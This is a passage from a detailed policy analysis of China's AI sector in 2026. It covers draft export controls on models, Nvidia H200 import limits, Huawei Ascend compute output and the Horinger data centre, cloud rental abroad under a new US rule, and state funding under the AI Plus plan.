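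The post also quoted Liu Jing and Liu Hongmei, two lawyers who took part in the consultations. They said officials had changed the control points for some AI technologies after the first draft, and that the published version reflected many of the companies' concerns. A state-affiliated account had good reason to choose lawyers who would say this, but the October text is milder than the ideas Reuters reported in July. It does not restrict API access, exempts published models and promises quick approval for new open releases.

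The Chinese draft has more in common with American policy than the post suggested. As a contrast, the post cited the "AI diffusion" framework, which the US Commerce Department issued in January 2025 and abandoned that May. That framework would have required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in the Chinese draft. Like the draft, it exempted published weights.

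### Where officials keep discretion

MOFCOM calls the new entries precise and limited, and says that most of the listed technologies have specific technical thresholds. This is true of a model's size, which a developer can simply count. Several other decisions depend on officials' judgement:

- **The ranking.** Neither the spokesperson's answers nor 南风窗 names the list that would decide which models are in the global top ten. A model could be eighth in mathematics and fifteenth in programming.
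- **The data.** A developer that trained on billions of web pages may not know whether officials would regard some of them as important data.
- **The risk of an installation abroad.** Automatic licences are available where the risk is "relatively controllable". A company's own cloud is the only example the spokesperson gave, which leaves open how officials would treat a joint venture or a rented data centre.
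- **The destination.** MOFCOM promises more support for certain exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body that China initiated. It could therefore approve a deal with one country and delay the same deal with another.
- **Further registrations.** The announcement lets MOFCOM require registration in cases beyond the three it defines, without revising the catalogue.

Exporters must decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list. If they are unsure, they can ask the ministries, but officials then learn of the deal. A company that guesses wrong could lose the contract, and officials could use the September exit rules to keep its staff from leaving the country. Cautious companies will probably register exports even when the thresholds do not require it, which will give MOFCOM more information about Chinese AI abroad.

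### Will large open releases end?

On the day of the announcement, Saillofest (2026) asked in *Pékin prépare un contrôle inédit sur l’exportation de ses modèles d’IA* whether this was the end of China's large open-source models. The July talks had given good reason to ask, since officials had discussed limits on open models as well as closed ones, and the legal experts' roundtable had proposed that the most sensitive models not be published.

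Later evidence suggests otherwise. DeepSeek and MiniMax completed their registrations within days. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 weights also became public while the draft was open for comment, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). GLM-5.3 would have been an obvious model for officials to hold back as a warning to other developers, because it is very good at reasoning about software vulnerabilities and the draft would restrict technology for finding them.

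The release does not show how officials would treat a similar model under the final catalogue. They might decide that a general model is not a tool for finding vulnerabilities, however good it is at finding them. They might also decide that it is one and still grant the automatic licence, which they had no power to refuse under the interim rule as written.

Catherine Thorbecke argues in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (The Straits Times, 2026) that Beijing is making clear it can shut off the flow of models, though it is not doing so now. This is probably the best reading of the draft. Before October, the export rules let a Chinese developer publish a large model without permission. Under the final catalogue, the developer would need a licence, which officials promise to grant almost at once. Without building a new system, they could later end the automatic procedure for some models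 and examine each release.

Political support for open models makes that unlikely in the near future. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called on countries to "encourage open source and openness", but also to keep AI secure and controllable. In August, Webster (2026) argued in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the government wanted both and had not decided how to balance them. The draft lets the government postpone that decision until a particular model makes it necessary.

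The first sign of a change in policy would be a final list that dropped the automatic licence for open-source releases or limited it to smaller models. Later signs would be harder to interpret, because a developer that announced an open model and then published only a weaker version could have commercial reasons for doing so. Delays between registration and release would be better evidence, but so far the only published examples are the two companies that finished within six days.

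## Nvidia imports, Huawei chips and China's supply of compute

The export catalogue covers technology that leaves China, but since 2025 Chinese officials have also limited imports of the American accelerators that Chinese companies most want to buy. In early November 2026 about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips were in storage in Hong Kong because officials had not approved large imports to the mainland, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). The US government was willing to let Chinese companies have such chips.

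### From the H20 to the H200

The first dispute was over the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia designed to stay within the American limits. In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence for it, and sales to China stopped. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* notes that Nvidia sold no H20s in China in its second fiscal quarter, which ended that July. In August the US government agreed to license sales in return for 15% of the revenue.

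By then Chinese officials had objections of their own. On 31 July 2025 the CAC summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "back-door" risks in the H20, citing calls by American lawmakers for location tracking in advanced chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. In August, Bloomberg reported that officials were urging companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. In September, the Financial Times reported that the CAC had told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia had made for China. In November, Reuters reported that new data centres with state funding had to use Chinese accelerators. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them.

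The H200 is a much better chip than the H20, and Chinese chips have yet to match it, though it is not Nvidia's newest. In late 2025, after a summit with Xi Jinping, President Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy it. In January 2026 the US government began to review export applications case by case. It also charged a 25% tariff on the chips, which pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan to China (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). The government approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) puts each company's allowance at up to 100,000 chips.

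Jeffrey Kessler of the Bureau of Industry and Security pressed his staff to speed up approval of Nvidia H200 sales to China, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. But in July he told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of the chips had reached mainland China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

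That month Chinese officials reportedly told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training. The total might be below 200,000, and officials wanted companies to use Chinese chips first for inference (running a finished model). By mid-August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). James adds that most of each company's American allowance had to stay outside the mainland.

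On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said, without explaining why, that the company was no longer shipping H200s and related chips to China. She had just replaced Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the sales. Huang returned on 23 November after Trump intervened, but ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia's Huang returns to cheers in China, but political hurdles mount* (2026) describes tighter American limits and new calls for self-reliance in Chinese state media. The Star's *Jensen Huang’s return steadies Nvidia* (2026) reported no easing by 28 November.

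| Period | What Washington allowed | What Beijing allowed |
|---|---|---|
| April to mid-July 2025 | No H20 sales without a licence | H20 imports, with no known limit |
| Mid-July to August 2025 | H20 sales, for 15% of the revenue | Purchases, but officials discouraged them |
| September to November 2025 | H20s and the RTX Pro 6000D | No RTX Pro 6000D orders by large technology companies; no foreign accelerators in new state-funded data centres |
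| January to June 2026 | H200 sales to approved buyers, with a 25% tariff | No large H200 imports |
| July to October 2026 | Up to 100,000 H200s for each approved buyer | About 10,000 each for several companies |
| November to early December 2026 | H200 sales still possible under licence, but Nvidia had stopped shipping | Still no large H200 imports |

Nvidia's sales figures are hard to reconcile with the reported 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales of the licensed chips to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October, which would be only $4,000 per chip if it covered all 600,000. A year earlier, a server with eight H200s sold in China for about 2 million yuan ($290,000), or roughly $36,000 per chip. If Kessler was right in July, earlier sales cannot explain much of the difference. Nvidia may not have counted most of the chips as sold, or the two anonymous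 sources for the Hong Kong figure may have overstated it.

### The trade-off

Analysts often measure compute in H100-equivalents, each equal to the peak arithmetic speed of an Nvidia H100, a chip that first shipped in 2022. The H200 is about as fast as the H100 but has more memory, so 600,000 H200s provide about 600,000 H100-equivalents. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026. If the Hong Kong figure is right, admitting the H200s would add compute to China's supply equal to about two-thirds of Huawei's output that year.

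A developer with fewer chips has to train a smaller model, spend longer training it or run fewer experiments. It also has to divide its chips between training models and serving paying users. Judging by prices, the shortage seems serious. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for an eight-chip H200 server, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's weaker RTX Pro 5500 cards, worth over $35 billion in total at list price.

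In return, Chinese chipmakers get customers who might otherwise buy from Nvidia. Guaranteed orders, along with state subsidies, make it safer to invest in factories. The orders also help with software, where Nvidia has one of its biggest advantages. Programmers have spent years writing and correcting code for CUDA, Nvidia's software for using its chips. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is far less mature.

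Epoch AI describes how Huawei's Ascend chips and their software could improve through use. Developers who have to use the chips find where the software is slow or fails. Huawei fixes these problems and learns what to improve in its next chip, which then helps the developers build better models. Chinese developers may also be more willing than American ones to share model details with a chipmaker, since many publish them anyway. Epoch AI thinks this process has started but that Huawei's CANN software is still years behind Nvidia's CUDA, and notes that Chinese laboratories still choose Nvidia when they can.

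### What limits Huawei's output

Huawei may struggle to fill its orders because it has trouble with the manufacturing process, the share of chips that work and, above all, memory.

Huawei relies increasingly on SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker. American controls keep SMIC from buying the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, so it prints the finest patterns in several passes with older machines. This is slower and more expensive. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, compared with about 224 million for the process that TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, uses for Nvidia's newest chips.

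The yield is the share of chips on a silicon wafer that work. A larger piece of silicon is more likely to contain a fatal defect. If defects fall at random, a simple estimate is:

yield = e^(−defects per cm² × area in cm²)

If there were one fatal defect for every 5 cm² of silicon, about 26% of 665 mm² pieces would work, compared with 45% of 400 mm² pieces. Huawei reduced the size of its pieces by roughly this much between the Ascend 910C, its best chip of 2025, and the Ascend 950, its main new chip of 2026. Epoch AI thinks yield was the likely reason. The smaller pieces make the newer chip slower. It has about half the 8-bit arithmetic speed of an H100, while the older chip has about three-quarters.

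High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is currently the tightest limit. It consists of stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor so that data can reach it quickly. Chinese companies bought more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM before American controls took effect in December 2024, but Epoch AI expects that stock to run out in 2026. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is only beginning to produce HBM in quantity. Huawei also has to compete for HBM with other Chinese chip designers, including Cambricon, Baidu and Alibaba.

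Huawei has responded by making one version of the Ascend 950, the 950PR, with slower memory that is easier to get. It keeps the scarce HBM for the other version, the 950DT.

### How much compute China makes

Epoch AI estimated Huawei's 2026 output by adding up how many chips each source of memory could support:

| Chip | Estimated units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
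| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

These add up to 1.5 million chips, nearly twice the 800,000 of 2025. The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei itself expected to ship the same number. To convert them into compute, take half an H100 for each 950 and 0.76 for each 910C:

(1,070,000 × 0.5) + (430,000 × 0.76) ≈ 862,000 H100-equivalents

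This is close to Epoch AI's more precise figure of 880,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million chips in the same year, equal to 23 million H100-equivalents. Huawei's compute output is therefore a little under 4% of Nvidia's, and at most 6% within Epoch AI's plausible range. The real gap is probably wider, because the comparison uses peak speed, which doesn't reflect Huawei's weaker software.

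About a third of Huawei's chips, accounting for roughly two-fifths of their total compute, depend on foreign memory, which makes the next two years difficult for the company. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), Huawei could make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output that year. Even if it smuggled ten times as much HBM as it could get at home, at a cost of more than $40 billion, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

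The gap also comes to depend less on memory supply and more on how much compute each company gets from its memory. In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei can get from Chinese makers, and gets 2.7 times as much compute from each gigabyte. Nvidia's output is therefore almost 200 times what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone. By 2028 Nvidia would have only 11 times as much memory but get nine times as much compute from each gigabyte, so the gap would still be about 100 times. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, a summary of the same research, Somala and Bye (2026) conclude that Huawei is unlikely to catch up by 2030.

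China's share of the world's AI compute is harder to estimate than Huawei's output. Huawei makes about 3.7% of the compute that it and Nvidia produce together in 2026. That figure excludes other Chinese designers, which would raise China's share, and American companies such as Google that make their own chips, which would lower it. It also excludes Nvidia chips that Chinese companies own or rent. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that even the American government cannot know how China uses compute without something like a rule requiring cloud companies to identify their customers.

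Chinese companies rent about 1 million H100-equivalents abroad. Together with Huawei's output, these equal nearly 8% of Huawei's and Nvidia's combined production for 2026. This figure is very rough because it mixes one year's production with rented chips that may be older, but it suggests that Chinese companies can use perhaps twice as much compute as Huawei produces in a year.

### Horinger and the cost of energy

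Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents in operation, according to Cottier and Bye's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026). That is about 7% of the compute at Colossus 2, the SpaceX site in Tennessee that they rank as the world's largest by this measure.

They worked this out mainly from satellite images. From the type, size and number of cooling units on the roofs, they estimated how much heat each building could remove, and so how much power its computers could use. They excluded one group of buildings that had too little cooling for AI chips. To decide which buildings were running, they looked for water vapour above the cooling towers and coloured blurs from moving fans. They then inferred which chips were inside from Huawei's sales, allowing four months for installation. They estimated that there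 were about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs.

Cottier and Bye's 90% confidence interval for Horinger runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly 3% to 12% of Colossus 2 if the estimate for that site is right. They searched widely for Chinese AI data centres and found two others that probably match or slightly exceed Horinger, so it is a fair guide to the size of China's largest sites but not much of a guide to the national total. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, about an eighth of Colossus 2's current capacity.

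Weaker chips use more energy for the same work because transistors from an older process generally need more power for each operation. A buyer also needs more chips, with more links between them and more cooling. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* describes a Huawei system that outperforms one of Nvidia's by joining 384 chips, but uses about four times the power.

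Horinger's computers draw an estimated 170 megawatts, or about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), Colossus 2 draws about 946 megawatts, which works out at about 0.8 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. Horinger therefore needs about two and a half times as much power as Colossus 2 for the same peak compute.

China can afford the electricity to run inefficient chips. Power cost $56 per megawatt-hour in some Chinese regions in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. At that price, running Horinger's computers at full power for a year would use about $83 million of electricity, or 1.3% of the $6.4 billion that Epoch AI estimates the site cost. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) argues that China's huge expansion of power generation could help it narrow the AI gap. But cheap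 power doesn't increase the supply of chips, and Huawei still has to produce enough of them.

### Serving users and training models

Chinese chips are already useful for inference. Separate groups of chips can serve different users, so a fault in one group need not stop the others. A company can also run each stage of inference on the chip that suits it. Reading a user's prompt takes a lot of arithmetic but relatively little memory traffic, and Huawei designed the 950PR for this stage. Writing the answer requires reading the model's weights from memory repeatedly, which suits the 950DT better.

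TechNode reported in December 2026 that, according to DeepSeek, Huawei's Ascend 950 was already handling substantial live customer traffic for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash model (*DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*). DeepSeek also published the code it uses to run its models on Ascend chips, which could save other companies some of the work of moving from Nvidia to Huawei.

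DeepSeek reportedly plans to use many more Huawei chips. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* describes a site of about one gigawatt in Ulanqab that could partly open in late 2027 or early 2028. The reports come from unnamed people, not from DeepSeek. If the site were as efficient as Horinger, a gigawatt would support about 480,000 H100-equivalents, which is more than half of Huawei's estimated output for 2026 but less than half of what Colossus 2 already has.

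Training a frontier model is much harder, because tens of thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly for weeks. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable, and predicts that developers will prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years.

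Since then, Chinese chips have begun to power training runs as well as inference, according to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether that is technically plausible. Even if Meituan is right, the model's size does not show how much compute went into it or how good it is.

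The Horinger campus has enough peak computing speed for a very large training run. Epoch AI estimates its peak at 1.6 × 10^20 8-bit operations per second. A run that achieved 30% of that would reach 10^26 operations, the compute threshold in China's draft export catalogue, in about 24 days, or about twice as long with the more common 16-bit arithmetic. These times assume that Huawei gives one customer the whole campus and that more than 100,000 chips in three buildings work together reliably, which nobody is known to have achieved with Ascend chips.

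### Compute rented abroad

Many Chinese developers avoid the problem by renting Nvidia chips in other countries. Chinese companies are using about 1 million H100-equivalents through foreign clouds in 2026, according to a South China Morning Post report cited in *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (ServerNews, 2026). This is slightly more than Huawei's output for the year. The October forecast was for 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

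Chinese import limits do not stop Chinese companies from using Nvidia chips abroad through the cloud, because the chips never enter China. Officials seem to prefer this to imports, since they reportedly required companies to keep most of their H200s outside the mainland. It was also legal under American rules, which did not cover cloud computing.

*China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) cites a report in The Information that Moonshot got most of its access to Nvidia chips through data centres outside China, and that these data centres played a vital role in training Kimi K3. A strong Chinese model may therefore have been trained on Nvidia chips abroad, so its existence is not evidence that Chinese chips can train one.

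The US government moved against this route on 19 November 2026. Its new rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). It also requires licences for shipping such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that issued the rule, says the rule should stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

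According to Parekh, existing data centres have 90 days to get a licence, until mid-February 2027. Moonshot has already dropped a planned $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia. The forecast of 2.8 million is therefore out of date unless American officials grant many licences or Chinese companies find ways to hide who is renting. The rule may also apply to H200s that Chinese companies kept abroad to satisfy their own government.

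### Do the import limits make China stronger?

Huang and Chinese officials agree that selling Nvidia chips to China helps keep it dependent on American technology. Huang has therefore argued for selling them, while Chinese officials limit purchases. In April 2026 Huang said that to "concede that market" would be "a disservice to our country", as quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). He had billions of dollars in sales at stake, but that does not make his argument wrong.

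The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues instead that the chips would strengthen China. If the United States exported 3 million H200s in 2026, China would gain more compute than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Chinese laboratories could use it to close the gap with American models. On this view, Chinese officials who turn away H200s are helping the United States limit China's compute.

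This second argument is more convincing for the next year or two. Huawei's output depends mainly on how much memory it can get, and demand is so strong that Huawei could probably sell every chip it makes even if H200s were available. Turning away H200s therefore leaves Chinese companies with less compute, or sends them abroad to rent it, without increasing the supply of Ascends.

The case for limiting Nvidia imports is that it could help Huawei improve its software over the long term. If engineers can train models on Nvidia chips, they have little reason to struggle with CANN, Huawei's software for its AI chips, and Huawei may never get the feedback it needs. In July, officials reportedly offered a compromise that would allow H200s for training and use Chinese chips for inference. This would give Huawei practice with inference but leave training, which is harder, to Nvidia.

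Officials can also argue that American supply is unreliable. Washington stopped H20 sales and allowed them again within months, and it gave foreign data centres 90 days' notice of the rule on remote access. But unreliable supply is a better reason to stockpile American chips than to refuse them, because chips already in a Chinese data centre keep working after exports stop. Refusing them makes more sense if the CAC really believes that someone could disable them remotely.

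Huawei's output could help settle the dispute. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028 if it uses only Chinese HBM. If it made 3 million that year without foreign memory, giving up compute in 2026 by limiting imports would look much wiser. That still wouldn't prove that the import limits caused the increase, since state money and the American controls also push companies to build up Chinese production.

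Clearer evidence would be a developer training a model close to the best American ones entirely on Chinese chips, and publishing how many chips it used, how long the run took and what share of the chips' peak speed it achieved. The evidence would be even stronger if the developer had permission to buy H200s and chose Ascend anyway.

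## The AI Plus plan and state finance

The Chinese government's main plan for AI sets numerical targets for how widely people and companies use AI, but none for how capable the models should be. The State Council released the "AI Plus" plan, *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025), on 26 August 2025. The plan fits a common view, repeated in ChinaTechNews' *China's Resolve in the AI Race* (2026), that American companies concentrate on advanced models while China concentrates on using AI across its industries. State funding fits this view less clearly.

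### Six fields and two targets

| Field | Examples from the plan |
|---|---|
| Science and technology | Large scientific models, shared research datasets |
| Industry | AI in product design and factories, farm drones, crop breeding |
| Consumption | AI phones and cars, home robots, companion apps |
| Livelihoods | Virtual teachers, help with medical diagnosis, care for the elderly |
| Governance | City management, government paperwork, disaster warnings |
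| Global cooperation | Open-source technology, help for developing countries |

The plan calls for the "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, but does not define the rate. It could be a share of people, companies or devices sold, and the devices range from cars to watches. If 80% of new phones in a city had AI functions, 40% of residents had used a chatbot and 10% of companies let an agent handle orders, the city would meet the 2027 target measured by devices sold but fall well short measured by people or companies.

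The progress figures have the same problem. The NDRC puts the penetration rate of AI in key industries at over 80%, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026). The targets are for devices and agents, so this figure does not show whether China is on course to meet them. In June 2025, shortly before the plan appeared, the China Internet Network Information Center found that 515 million people, or 36.5% of the population, used generative AI.

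Ministries have since written narrower plans that are easier to check. The manufacturing plan calls for 1,000 benchmark companies, according to CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*. By 2028, the software plan is meant to bring AI coding tools to more than 20,000 major software companies and produce 100 model applications for agents (Yan, 2026, *China looks to AI to sharpen software sector's competitive edge*). The government has also set up more than 30 pilot bases where companies can try out AI before buying it. An industrial software company is building one in Jinan, with 20 demonstration projects planned.

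The 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, calls for the full implementation of AI Plus, according to People's Daily Online's *'AI Plus' shapes a new form of intelligent economy* (2026). Wang Ruomeng of the NDRC said that projects in mining, work at height and disaster response would get priority.

### The instruments

The State Council's plan promises more state finance, "patient capital" and help through government purchasing, but gives no amounts. These are the main instruments, several of which are older than the plan:

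| Instrument | Who provides it | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Semiconductor fund, third phase | Finance ministry, state banks and other state investors | 344 billion yuan |
| National AI fund | The semiconductor fund | 60 billion yuan ($9 billion) over 13 years |
| China Internet Investment Fund | Founded by the CAC and the finance ministry | 100 billion yuan planned, 30 billion paid in |
| China Mobile's industry fund | China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company | 26 billion yuan |
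| City AI funds | Local state companies, sometimes with private partners | Often about 1 billion yuan each |
| Compute vouchers | Cities | 600 million yuan in Shanghai, announced in July 2025 |
| Cheap electricity | Provinces | Up to half the bill for some data centres |
| State purchasing | Ministries, local governments and state companies | No published total |

Adding these amounts together would double-count the national AI fund's money, which is part of the semiconductor fund's. The figures for the three investment funds below the semiconductor fund come from *中网投、中移动链长基金、国智投的 AI 项目投资统计* (2026), which the investment blog 战投观察 compiled from company registers and news reports.

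The China Internet Investment Fund, which the CAC helped found, has backed six developers of large models. The CAC also decides which chatbots may launch, and the fund owns shares in some of the companies that make them.

A compute voucher pays part of a company's bill for renting accelerators. It helps start-ups that cannot afford the computers, as long as there are suitable chips to rent. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were offering electricity discounts to data centres that use Chinese chips. These discounts lower the total cost of AI only slightly, because electricity is a small part of it, as at Huawei's Horinger data centre.

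State purchasing may matter more, though it is the hardest to measure. It includes purchases of the Chinese accelerators that state-funded data centres have to use. China Mobile both buys and invests. Its fund put money into Arclight Quantum (弧光量子), which already supplied China Mobile's cloud business, and the two companies then began joint research.

### From the finance ministry to DeepSeek

In January 2025, seven months before the AI Plus plan, the finance ministry and MIIT set up the national AI fund with 60 billion yuan from the semiconductor fund. The AI fund may invest only in AI. In June 2026 DeepSeek, which had never taken outside money, raised about 50 billion yuan. The AI fund paid about 980 million yuan for 0.28% of the company.

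That was about 2% of the round. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, put in about 20 billion yuan of his own money and kept control, although people had expected the semiconductor fund to lead the round, according to Jiang (2026) in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*.

DeepSeek raised money again in November, reportedly about 105.5 billion yuan, at a valuation of 615.5 billion yuan ($92 billion). Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* reports that the new investors' holding company owns 17.3% of DeepSeek. If the AI fund bought no more shares, its stake shrank to about 0.23% but rose in value to about 1.4 billion yuan. The state had made a paper profit of about 45% in five months. Calling the investment a subsidy would be misleading, because the state invested on roughly the same terms as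 private investors.

State-owned China Mobile provided about 7.7% of DeepSeek's November round. Based on the reported total, that is 8.1 billion yuan, more than eight times what the AI fund had invested. China Telecom, another state-owned company, also invested. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* describes powerful state-backed institutions among the investors. Both telecoms companies sell cloud services and may have had commercial reasons to invest in a leading model developer, so it is unclear whether their investments were industrial policy.

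The AI fund has been slow to spend. Caixin's *工信部：600亿元国家AI基金投出一批项目 人工智能企业超6600家* (2026) reports that on 19 October an MIIT official, Wei Wei, said the fund had invested in a number of good projects but did not name them. 战投观察 found about 16 investments and could trace about 5.4 billion yuan, 9% of the fund, after 21 months. TechNode's *Kuaishou’s Kling AI brings in China AI fund with RMB1.4 billion investment* (2026) also reports the largest investment of known size, 1.4 billion yuan in Kling AI, the video-generation business of the app company Kuaishou. The true total is probably higher, since the fund also led a funding round of more than $3.5 billion for Moonshot and its share of that round is unknown.

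### State money and private money

DeepSeek's two funding rounds in 2026 totalled about 155 billion yuan, more than two and a half times the size of the national AI fund. Other developers have also found plenty of investors. In June, Z.ai was worth $95 billion on the stock market and MiniMax $17.7 billion, while private investors valued Moonshot at $30 billion. Dina (2026), in *China's AI funding surge mints a unicorn every 5 days*, counts 381 Chinese "unicorns", private companies worth at least $1 billion.

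The largest sums come from companies that build data centres. The consultancy Rhodium Group expects 13 Chinese companies to spend 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) on AI infrastructure in 2026, twice as much as in 2025, according to Radar Digital's *China doubles AI investment to US$ 139 billion*. ByteDance accounts for much of the increase. The national AI fund could cover less than a month of this spending.

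| Money | Amount in yuan | Period |
|---|---|---|
| National AI fund, traceable investments | 5.4 billion | January 2025 to October 2026 |
| National AI fund, total | 60 billion | 13 years |
| DeepSeek's two funding rounds | About 155 billion | June to November 2026 |
| AI infrastructure, 13 Chinese companies | 932 billion | 2026 |
| American AI infrastructure, implied by Rhodium's comparison | 4.7 to 6.2 trillion | 2026 |

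The last row follows from Rhodium's estimate that the Chinese build-out is 15% to 20% as large as the American one, which implies American spending of roughly $700 billion to $930 billion. BMI, Fitch's research arm, reports a wider gap, with private AI investment in the United States about 23 times that in mainland China. The two figures probably measure different things, since Rhodium's 13 companies include telecoms operators, which are state-owned in China.

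China's private AI spending also depends partly on the state. American technology giants increasingly borrow by selling bonds, while Chinese companies rely more on selling shares and borrowing from banks that are mostly state-controlled. Chinese companies may need to do more of both, because Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together spent 16 billion yuan more than their businesses brought in during the first half of 2026.

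### Idle data centres and duplicated funds

On 25 November *Study Times*, the newspaper of the Communist Party's main training school, criticised local governments for acquiring land and buying chips without finding out what customers needed. It put occupancy of China's data centre racks at 71.4% at the end of June, Radar Digital reports. Occupancy is only a rough measure of waste, because an empty rack may hold no chips and a rented one may be full of chips that are barely used.

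The more serious problem is that many local centres have chips too weak to run the latest large models well, while companies compete for the good chips. Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* quotes Zheng Zheng, a Shanghai data centre executive, as saying that "surplus and shortage of computing power exist at the same time." A city can therefore report a large amount of compute and still have little that DeepSeek would want to rent.

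Local funds look similar too. Shenyang has a 1-billion-yuan AI fund for robots and manufacturing (Yao, 2026, *一周产业基金｜银行系AIC加码早期投资；沈阳发布10亿元AI基金*). Yao's June round-up of new funds lists one of the same size in Wuhan for AI and humanoid robots. Some overlap is useful, because nobody knows which robot company will succeed. But a city that invests to attract a factory may keep supporting a weak company to protect local jobs. Towns and counties are also competing for data centres, and *Backlash vs boom* (Frank Chen, 2026) reports worries about overbuilding.

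On a visit to Inner Mongolia in October, Xi Jinping warned against disorderly expansion of technology industries. The NDRC still projects about 4 trillion yuan of new direct investment in computing infrastructure between 2026 and 2030.

There is much less evidence about what this spending has achieved. The NDRC's 80% figure measures how widespread AI is, not how much it raises output, though Wang Ruomeng said AI had shown "enormous potential" to raise efficiency and cut costs. A factory that uses a chatbot to write safety notices could count as an adopter. Revenue is a slightly better guide, since customers seldom keep paying for something that doesn't help them. Chinese models bring in an estimated $10.7 billion a year, about 8% of this year's infrastructure spending. Revenue understates their use, because companies can run open-weight models without paying the developer. A convincing test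 would compare output per worker at factories in the pilot programmes with output per worker at similar factories outside them.

### Wide use or the most capable model?

According to a commentary in the South China Morning Post, the AI Plus plan stops short of pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), but its emphasis on basic capabilities suggests wider ambitions. The plan does call for better models, new model designs, AI chips and "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters. These passages are short and have no deadlines, whereas the adoption targets have dates and percentages. The text alone better supports the view that China's priority is wide use.

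China's leading developers describe their goals very differently. According to a source Jiang cites, Liang repeatedly told investors in May that DeepSeek was pursuing AGI and had no interest in anything that did not make its models more intelligent. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said AGI was only a starting point and the ultimate goal was superintelligence.

DeepSeek's spending plans match Liang's words. Founders have good reason to state ambitious goals, since a modest one would not attract 100 billion yuan, but the new money is for training, compute and recruitment, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026). An analyst quoted there expects most leading Chinese models to grow to between 5 trillion and 8 trillion parameters next year. A company that only wanted to put AI in factories could use much smaller models.

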